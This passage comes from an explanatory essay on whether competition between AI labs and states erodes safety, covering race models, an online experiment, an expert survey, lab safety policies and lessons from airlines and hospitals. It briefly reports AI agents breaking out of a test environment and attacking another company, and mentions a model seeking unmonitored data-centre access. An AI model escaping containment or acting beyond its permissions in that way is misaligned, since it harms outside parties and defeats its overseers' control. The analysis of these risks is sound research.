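If the first system doesn't block the second, the danger increases because the loser's system could also escape control. If each system has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 36%. With W = L = 10 and d = 90, building when the other side builds is then worth −32.4, while holding back is worth −26. Restraint becomes the best choice whatever the other side does. This result is sensitive to L, though. If L were 30 instead of 10, building would again be the better reply to a builder, worth −38.8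 against −42 for holding back.

### Leaders who want to win

All these models treat countries as rational players who want security and prosperity, but presidents and chief executives make the decisions, and some may see defeat as the worst possible outcome. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

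If defeat were as bad as extinction, so that L = 9W, restraint at a 20% risk would need 80% trust. That is a lot of trust, but an agreement could still hold, because a leader who dreads defeat would gain nothing by breaking it once sure that the other side is complying.

A leader who values victory for its own sake is a harder case. If winning is worth three times as much to such a leader and d stays at 90, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%. At a 20% risk, the game is then a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt, and proof that the rival has stopped only makes building more attractive. In practice, this motive is hard to tell apart from self-defence, because a leader who wants supremacy has an incentive to claim to be acting defensively.

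Private interests, such as the hope of a much longer life, can also raise W. The post's author thinks government leaders probably don't take this into account but the heads of AI labs very well might. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has to think about an election every four years. Voters would notice a lead over China before the next election, while a catastrophe might come under a successor.

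## How does rivalry change speed and safety effort?

Every month a lab divides its staff and computing power among building more capable models, safety work and serving customers, and pressure from rivals may change that division by a little or a lot. A game with only two choices, racing or holding back, leaves out most of what a lab decides. Several theorists, starting with Armstrong and colleagues in 2013, have modelled competitors who choose how careful to be.

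### Caution as a handicap

In one model of the race, each team starts with a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so full safety lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

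A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Every team has a safety level of 0.4. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. Winning is worth 0.4 more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.002. The extra 0.01 risk of disaster matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is also 0.002. No team gains by changing its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With two teams, each wins half the time, so the expected loss from cutting safety is larger and both keep full safety. Extra teams are dangerous because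 each team is less likely to build the AI and so has less reason to make it safe.

### What rivals know about one another

Knowledge makes matters worse in most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues study. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
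| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead of the second team it is. With enmity (e) at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can keep its safety level no higher than 0.3. Above that, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety further and overtaking the leader than by losing. At an enmity of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6, but if the two teams are equally capable, they abandon safety altogether.

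The risk is sometimes higher when teams know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. If e and µ are both 0.5, so that capability varies little and cutting corners matters a lot, the risk is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second. When teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can lower the risk. If capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

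The result also depends on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part. A higher score improves a state's odds by an amount that depends on a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives one of two states a 65% chance of winning, while at m = 1 it gives 52%. In the paper's main illustration, revealing everyone's capabilities raises the risk when m is above 6 and lowers it when m is below 6. If a small lead counts for little, states that discover a wide gap compete less hard, and states that discover a narrow one have less to gain by cutting corners.

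They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly. In 1961 it discovered that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over a thousand. The example fits the model only loosely, because the Americans were misinformed as well as uninformed.

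How much a lead matters in AI may be changing. OpenAI lost first place in sales in 2026 and has suffered only modestly, which suggests that losing a lead isn't very damaging and that comparing models openly does little harm. If AI research begins to compound, a lead of a few weeks could matter much more, and open comparison could make evenly matched rivals reckless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, not just the winner, can endanger everyone through a failed test. This makes the race more dangerous because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

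### More labs sharing the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety lowers a team's score in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner and that AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

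They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive who warns of disaster, spends billions on AI and asks for regulation is consistent.

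More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number, and more dangerous when it is above. This makes subsidies and limits on computing power hard to judge without knowing how many serious competitors there are. The paper finds that consolidation can help in some circumstances, but it doesn't weigh this against the concentration of power that fewer labs would bring.

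*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, no matter who causes it. The risk is therefore the same whether a lab deploys now or waits, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. That follows if a lab's own caution doesn't change the danger, but if each lab's speed adds to the danger, the risk deters it somewhat.

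### Two kinds of hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivalry changes speed and safety effort. The model runs month by month through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can do all of a lab's coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

Each lab divides its compute among three uses. In the basic scenario, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, whatever the labs do. Capability grows faster with more research compute, but with diminishing returns. The model's figures imply that quadrupling the compute roughly doubles the speed. Better models also speed up research, which becomes ten times as productive over the period.

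Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. In the basic scenario, a month of safety work removes about 8% of the hazard still to come. Half of this learning needs no computing power, so giving safety research five times the compute makes knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast.

The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

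Here h is the state hazard, the danger of having a model as capable as the current one, for example that it might look for unmonitored access to its company's data centre. The step hazard, k × speed, is the danger from advancing, for example that a training run might produce a model more capable than anyone expected. S is the stock of safety knowledge.

A lab that goes half as fast faces half the step hazard each month for twice as many months, so its total step hazard stays the same. Its total state hazard doubles because that hazard lasts twice as long. Slowing down therefore makes the lab safer only by giving safety knowledge more time to build up. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither racing labs nor an industry acting together would slow down in this model. If researchers can learn little about safety until they have more capable systems, a slowdown would help much less than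 Gan expects.

His companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows how the monthly hazard of catastrophe rises at full speed. It starts at 0.0047, about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in the first month, and ends at 1.20, a rate that would bring a 70% chance in a month. Without safety knowledge, it would end at 5.6.

### Why a lab won't wait

If there is a catastrophe, every lab gets nothing. Otherwise, in the basic scenario, each of the three labs keeps a business worth 1, and the one that wins commercial leadership gets another 3. A lab that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

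Arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff. Receiving the payoff earlier accounts for 0.25 points, at a discount rate of 3% a year, and the better odds account for the other 2.5. Arriving sooner also adds danger, but each lab's system causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab would have to cut its own system's hazard by about 8.3 points to lower the total by 2.75. It will wait another month only if the delay achieves at least that much.

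A body that set one pace for all three labs would wait even if waiting cut the hazard by only 0.25 points. It would count all of the hazard, and the industry as a whole gains nothing by competing for the prize, because some lab wins it whatever the common pace.

Two forces thus make a racing lab 33 times as impatient as the industry would be if it acted together. They are the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, which is the danger a lab's speed creates for others. Gan counts only the danger to the other labs. His common rule would maximise the three companies' combined profits, and it leaves out everyone else's lives and whatever they would gain from AI.

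### The scenario in numbers

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the first row is assumed. The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that gave both figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then chose how much a head start matters so that labs would settle on that share. He describes the result as an illustrative scenario. The model calculates how far the other rows differ from the first.

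The safety yield, which drives those differences, is based on another borrowed figure. AI Futures Project guessed that having outside assessors limit each company's risk could reduce the danger to about 40%. Gan applies that 40% to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to achieve it.

Labs could finish with only 0.06% of their compute because the compute keeps doubling. After 69 months they would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than their entire original stock. If chips or electricity ran short, labs following the common rule would need more than 69 months to finish.

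If one lab acts alone and cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since in their model a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. The rivals in Gan's model also slow down, but not by enough.

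In both models, more labs mean more speed, but for different reasons. In Gan's model, each extra lab has its own compute instead of a share of a fixed pool, and it is one more rival to take the prize from. The basic version of his model assumes that extra labs don't add danger in themselves. If they do, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five labs.

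### How much the contest explains

Removing the two forces one at a time gives four possible risks of catastrophe:

| | Each lab counts a third of its hazard | Each lab counts all of its hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps win the prize | 75% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help win the prize | 12% | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total drop to 6%. Removing the hazard externality first cuts the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the drop. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of its hazard triples the weight it puts on every gain from speed, including its gain in the contest. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the drop to the contest.

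If he instead assumes a 25% risk at full speed, the contest's average share falls to 44%. The fitted contest is weaker because labs facing less danger need less of a push to race at the same pace. Below a risk of about 12%, the calculation breaks down because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs beyond 50% research.

The 65% comes from assuming that labs know the danger is 75% and calculating how strong a motive they would need to race anyway. Real labs respond to the risk they believe in. Amodei and Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and in the model a lab that believed the risk was 10% would race this hard without any prize for speed. Rivalry may still drive the labs, but the 65% doesn't measure its effect.

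### Why a safety quota does so little

If a regulator made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety research, five times the share in the basic scenario, the race would still carry a 53.6% risk. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

Part of the reason is that five times the compute produces only 1.6 times the knowledge per month. By the model's formulas, the quota would have cut the risk from 75% to about 46% if the labs had kept their research at 50%. But knowing more about safety makes speed less dangerous, so the labs put all their remaining compute into research and finish in about 16 months instead of 18, which cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Similarly, if safety research becomes more productive without any extra compute, labs cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain by going faster.

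Even without this response, the race would be too short. Total safety knowledge is the amount gained per month multiplied by the number of months. The quota raises the monthly amount, while the common rule adds four years. Gan expects the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 to leave the pace unchanged for the same reason, since it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

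### If every lab published everything

The one other way to slow the race in the model is to require every lab to publish each advance in capability as soon as it finds one, though this may at first seem likely to speed the race up. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, and each lab's research would advance it for everyone.

If the labs shared one frontier, the contest would disappear, because no lab could get ahead. The hazard externality would disappear too. A lab working on its own private system keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. On a shared frontier, its work advances the whole industry by a third as much as it would have advanced the private system, so the lab gets a third of both the benefit and the danger. It then weighs the two as the industry would, and the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule,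 0.06% research, without any rule on speed. Removing only the contest would leave them at 0.33%.

Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Research that stays private gives a lab a reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

AI labs have become more secretive. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in February 2024 that the top AI companies had begun asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Some safety research also stays private, according to *On closed door AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that methods for supervising AI systems also help make them more capable, which gives a lab a commercial reason to keep the methods private.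 Anthropic had a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment.

Partial openness could even make the race more dangerous. If labs published enough to stay close to each other but withheld enough to make a lead worth having, they would create the conditions that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous. Full publication avoids this only because no lab can then gain a lead.

### Where the model breaks down

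If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no prize, however sensitive to speed, makes it an equilibrium for labs to spend 50% of their compute on research. The same 75% risk is spread over fewer months, so each month with a dangerous model is worse, and labs have a separate reason to hurry through. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend 50% on research does better by almost stopping its research or going at full speed than by matching them. Gan cites published forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, so takeoffs too short for this equilibrium fall within the range he regards as realistic. If the contest is instead as strong as in his basic scenario, labs facing a nine-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research.

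The calibration also fails if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable models rather than from advancing them, or if the 12-month pause would leave a risk of more than about 49%. If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, his search finds no equilibrium in which all the labs behave alike.

Each lab in the model must also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff. By the model's formulas, labs under the common rule take about 64 of the 69 months to get halfway to the final level of capability. The second half, which carries three-quarters of the danger at full speed, takes about five months, compared with about three in the race. The low risk under the rule therefore depends on what researchers learn from early systems still applying to much more capable ones. AI Futures Project criticises fixed limits on research compute because it thinks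 extra time is most useful late in the process, when AI systems can help with safety work. A rule that let the labs move quickly at first and slow down later might achieve as much in less time.

With a fixed share, labs also can't react when a rival pulls ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets them react, and finds that the same firms could settle into either racing or pacing.

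The other large omission is customers. Labs gain nothing in the payoffs from compute that serves customers, and they get their new chips whatever they sell. A real lab that put 95% of its compute into research would have little revenue to pay for the next data centre, which should slow the fastest races in the table. The omission also affects the quota, because Gan has to assume a fixed share for safety research. If his labs could choose the share, they would move compute from customers to safety without lowering their own payoffs.

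## Does competition weaken safety in practice?

Models of the race assume that a lab with rivals will give up some safety for speed. It is hard to check whether real labs do this, because every frontier lab has rivals and nobody can observe the same lab without them. A lab that cuts its testing from months to weeks may be reacting to a competitor, or it may have found faster tests or decided that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from laboratory games, expert opinion, the companies' own conduct, and industries where some firms faced more competition than others.

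### A model of imitation

In evolutionary game theory, players try a strategy and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions works s times as fast, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

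Suppose s is 1.5, p is 60% and the prize is close. If two safe developers split the prize, we can set each one's return per unit of time to 1. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 2, and reaches it 1.5 times as fast, but keeps it only 40% of the time. Its return is therefore 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, compared with 1 if it were safe.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
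| You are safe | 1 | 0 |
| You are unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two unsafe developers get 0.6 each instead of 1.

More generally, two developers are better off both being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safety spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average against a mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into a race that leaves them all worse off. Below 33%, they gain from taking the risk, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers' payoffs. If a setback also hurt the public, regulation would be worth having at much lower risks.

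The distance to the prize matters too. When it is many steps away, developers depend mainly on what they earn along the way, and those who start safe and then copy their rival's last move do well. When the prize is close, copying doesn't help, because an unsafe rival takes a lead in the first round that the copier never makes up. An earlier draft, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, concludes that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could itself make developers less careful.

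### Putting people in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or dropped out. Each person played a company competing against one other player's company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choices.

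| Your choice | Steps forward | Points if rival is safe | Points if rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

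The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, and it didn't. In a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time.

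The payoffs help explain why a 90% risk deterred so few people. In a nine-round game, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% chance of losing it, and can expect about 99 points. Players could take a small risk for a large reward, whereas a developer in the 2019 model that never takes precautions bears the full risk.

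After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. After a round in which a player had chosen safe, seeing the rival choose unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe next, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. The regression they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being riskier in general, gives a smaller effect (50% to 57%) that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

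The result in the title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that those ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

The game can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group of people developing alone. It also leaves out the public, since a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. A real lab bears only part of the danger it creates, so it has less reason for caution than these players did. On the other hand, a lab has customers, regulators and worried employees, and it has more than two minutes to make each decision. The finding most likely to carry over to labs is that players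 copied their rivals, because people also tend to copy their partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If labs do the same, they could copy a rival's caution as well as its recklessness.

### What experts believe

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

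Competition among developers and states had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the 24 risks. The other two were more likely to cause a catastrophe, at about 21% each compared with 16.6% for competition. Practical precautions cut the chance for competition to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. Competition wasn't among the five most common answers when the experts each named the three risks that worried them most.

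These figures are weak evidence on whether competition weakens safety, because the survey defined the risk as competition "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". That definition assumes the effect, so the experts were judging only how bad the result would be. They had also volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a good record in forecasting. Han is a co-author, so the survey isn't fully independent of the experiment.

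The experts' written comments are more useful, since some describe a mechanism. One expected firms to release models they knew to be dangerous, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Another thought the industry could cool the race fairly easily if developers jointly owned an insurance company that set minimum standards and policed its members. This expert reasoned that no developer wants an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

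### Less time for testing

In 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. The *Financial Times* had reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models, and linked the change to pressure to stay competitive.

Rivalry is a plausible cause of the shorter testing schedule, but the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of care. OpenAI was automating many of its tests, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing. A better measure would be whether testers missed more serious problems as the schedule shrank.

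### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are better evidence, because companies use them to state how rivals affect their plans. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that if a competitor released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

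The clause allows OpenAI to loosen its limits, which doesn't mean it has. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's leaders approve or reject internal safety recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. So the people who decide whether a rival has changed the risks also want to keep up with that rival. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

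In February, Anthropic (2026) went further and announced a policy rewrite that dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safety measures. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

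The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

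It still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some circumstances. Such models are, roughly, those that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. METR estimated a speed-up close to that doubling at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained |
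| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their measures, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table omits the case in which a developer has a close rival that is careless about safety, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

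Here a company has said that competition weakened a safety promise, which is more direct evidence than a survey can offer. But this doesn't show that competition weakened the safeguards themselves. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic also loosened the promise in advance. It says the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals carried on, hasn't yet arisen.

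Competition probably wasn't the only reason Anthropic changed its policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake to begin with. Mowshowitz considers the press's focus on competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. He also thinks Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. If he is right, Anthropic's response to the race has also made it harder for them to stop racing.

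A company that wanted fewer restrictions for its own reasons could also use its rivals as an excuse. Anthropic's later conduct counts somewhat against that reading. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026.

### The agents that escaped

Competition is harder to blame for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. A developer with no rivals could also train agents by rewarding results and have the same accident.

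Competition could have contributed in other ways. OpenAI might have isolated the test environment poorly to save time, or run a large swarm of agents before studying how smaller groups behaved. Showing this would require evidence of a particular decision, such as managers rejecting a safeguard that engineers had proposed because it would delay a release. Without such evidence, we can conclude from the incident that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but we can't tell why they were.

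The calls for pacing that followed suggest that a visible accident can also push rivals towards caution.

### When competition rewards care

Competition can push companies to rush out products, but it can also make their mistakes expensive, because customers and investors sometimes punish carelessness. In February 2023 Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

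Reliability matters even more for agents, because a business that gives one access to its accounts can lose money when it fails. Holding back a strong model needn't hurt sales either. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue the same year it restricted Mythos, though its coding tool probably contributed more to that than its caution did.

Labs also keep some safety promises that no rival forces on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to find weaknesses at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to report them. Anthropic set this goal itself and also judged that it had met it.

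### What happened in other industries

Airlines are an encouraging example. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that price competition would make airlines spend less on maintenance. The rate of fatal accidents continued to fall, but the government had kept its safety rules, so all airlines still had to meet the same minimum standards. Financial pressure still had some effect. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents, particularly among smaller carriers.

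Aircraft manufacturing is less reassuring. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model, so it updated its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, so it played down a new automatic control system. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee listed the pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes, along with a regulator that had left too much of the checking to Boeing. The market punished Boeing, costing it billions of dollars, but only after the crashes.

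English hospitals offer something closer to an experiment because the rules of competition changed. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts partly on price, and death rates were not public. Carol Propper and colleagues found that more people died after heart attacks where competition was stronger. From 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital, fixed the prices and published more information about quality. Studies of that period found that death rates fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. Competition seems to have improved care when hospitals could win patients only through quality, and worsened it when they could win contracts by making cuts that nobody saw.

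Even when customers can see quality, competition doesn't help safety if they don't want it. In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions. Victor Bennett and colleagues found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and that drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. The drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the pollution harmed other people.

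Frontier AI has features of all these cases. An agent that deletes a customer's files is like an unsafe airline, because the customer suffers and can leave. Competition should therefore make agents more reliable. Protection against catastrophe is more like the exhaust test. A company that buys an AI model gains almost nothing from the filters that stop strangers from using it to make biological weapons, and it loses something whenever those filters block a legitimate request.

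## Can rival companies slow down by choice?

Few customers would pay a lab extra to prevent a catastrophe, but the lab has its own reason to care, since a catastrophe could end its business. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when that reason would be enough for two profit-seeking firms to slow down without a government making them. The firms in their model watch each other and can change speed at any moment, whereas the labs in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it.

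### A safety line that rises

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety line marks the highest capability people can currently handle. The line rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1 and doesn't depend on what the firms do. If either firm is above the line, both face a hazard, which is a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Otherwise there is no hazard. The hazard may grow with the distance above the line, and it continues during a pause until the line catches up.

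Each additional unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by e^α, and each additional unit of its rival's capability multiplies its profit by e^(−β). Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance by the same amount than if neither advances.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always moves as fast as it can. A pacing firm that is behind races until it catches up. If it is ahead, it may keep going for a while, but then it usually stops until its rival catches up. Once level, the two firms move up the safety line together at speed g. A firm that breaks away gains little, because its rival immediately starts racing too.

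### When pacing pays

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, α is 0.4 and β is 0.35. In a year, the firm's profit rises 49% if it races while its rival stands still, and falls 30% if it stands still while its rival races. If both race, each firm's profit rises about 5%. The safety line rises by half a unit a year (g = 0.5), the firms discount future profits by 10% a year, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the line.

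If both firms pace for a year instead of racing, each ends up half a unit less capable. That costs each of them 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.35), or 2.5% of its profit from then on, and in return they avoid a year of hazard. Joint pacing therefore pays both firms better than joint racing if

hazard > (1 − g) × (α − β)

which in this case means more than 2.5% a year. At a 5% hazard, pacing forever is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05), or 13.3 years of today's profit. Racing forever is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.05 + 0.05), or 10 years.

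This tells us which outcome the firms would prefer as a pair. Whether a firm would slow down alone is a separate calculation. Take a firm that is slightly ahead and on the safety line, with a rival that always races. By keeping to the line, it puts off the danger until the rival overtakes it. But it loses more than it would if both slowed, because the rival gains on it in the meantime. Slowing down alone pays only if

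hazard > (1 − g) × α

or 20% a year in the example.

| Hazard per year above the line | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.3 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 15% | 13.3 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% | 13.3 | 3.3 | Only pacing |

At 2%, either firm would prefer a race and can start one by speeding up, so no promise to pace would last. At 15%, two racing firms have a 78% chance of disaster within ten years, and each would be far better off if both paced. But neither gains by slowing down alone, so they may keep racing. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. At 25%, a firm in the lead would pace even if it were sure its rival would never slow down.

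The middle region is wide in this example because most of what a firm gains from its own progress comes at its rival's expense. If progress mainly created new customers, the two thresholds would be close together.

Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If the line rose by three-quarters of a unit a year, the thresholds would be 1.25% and 10%. In Gan's model, labs speed up when safety research improves, which cancels part of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead become more willing to pace, because they give up less by keeping to a line that rises quickly.

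Firms that are already above the line can still pause until it reaches them, but only if the wait is short enough. At a 5% hazard, two firms level with each other would wait up to about 4.6 years, but would keep racing if the wait were longer.

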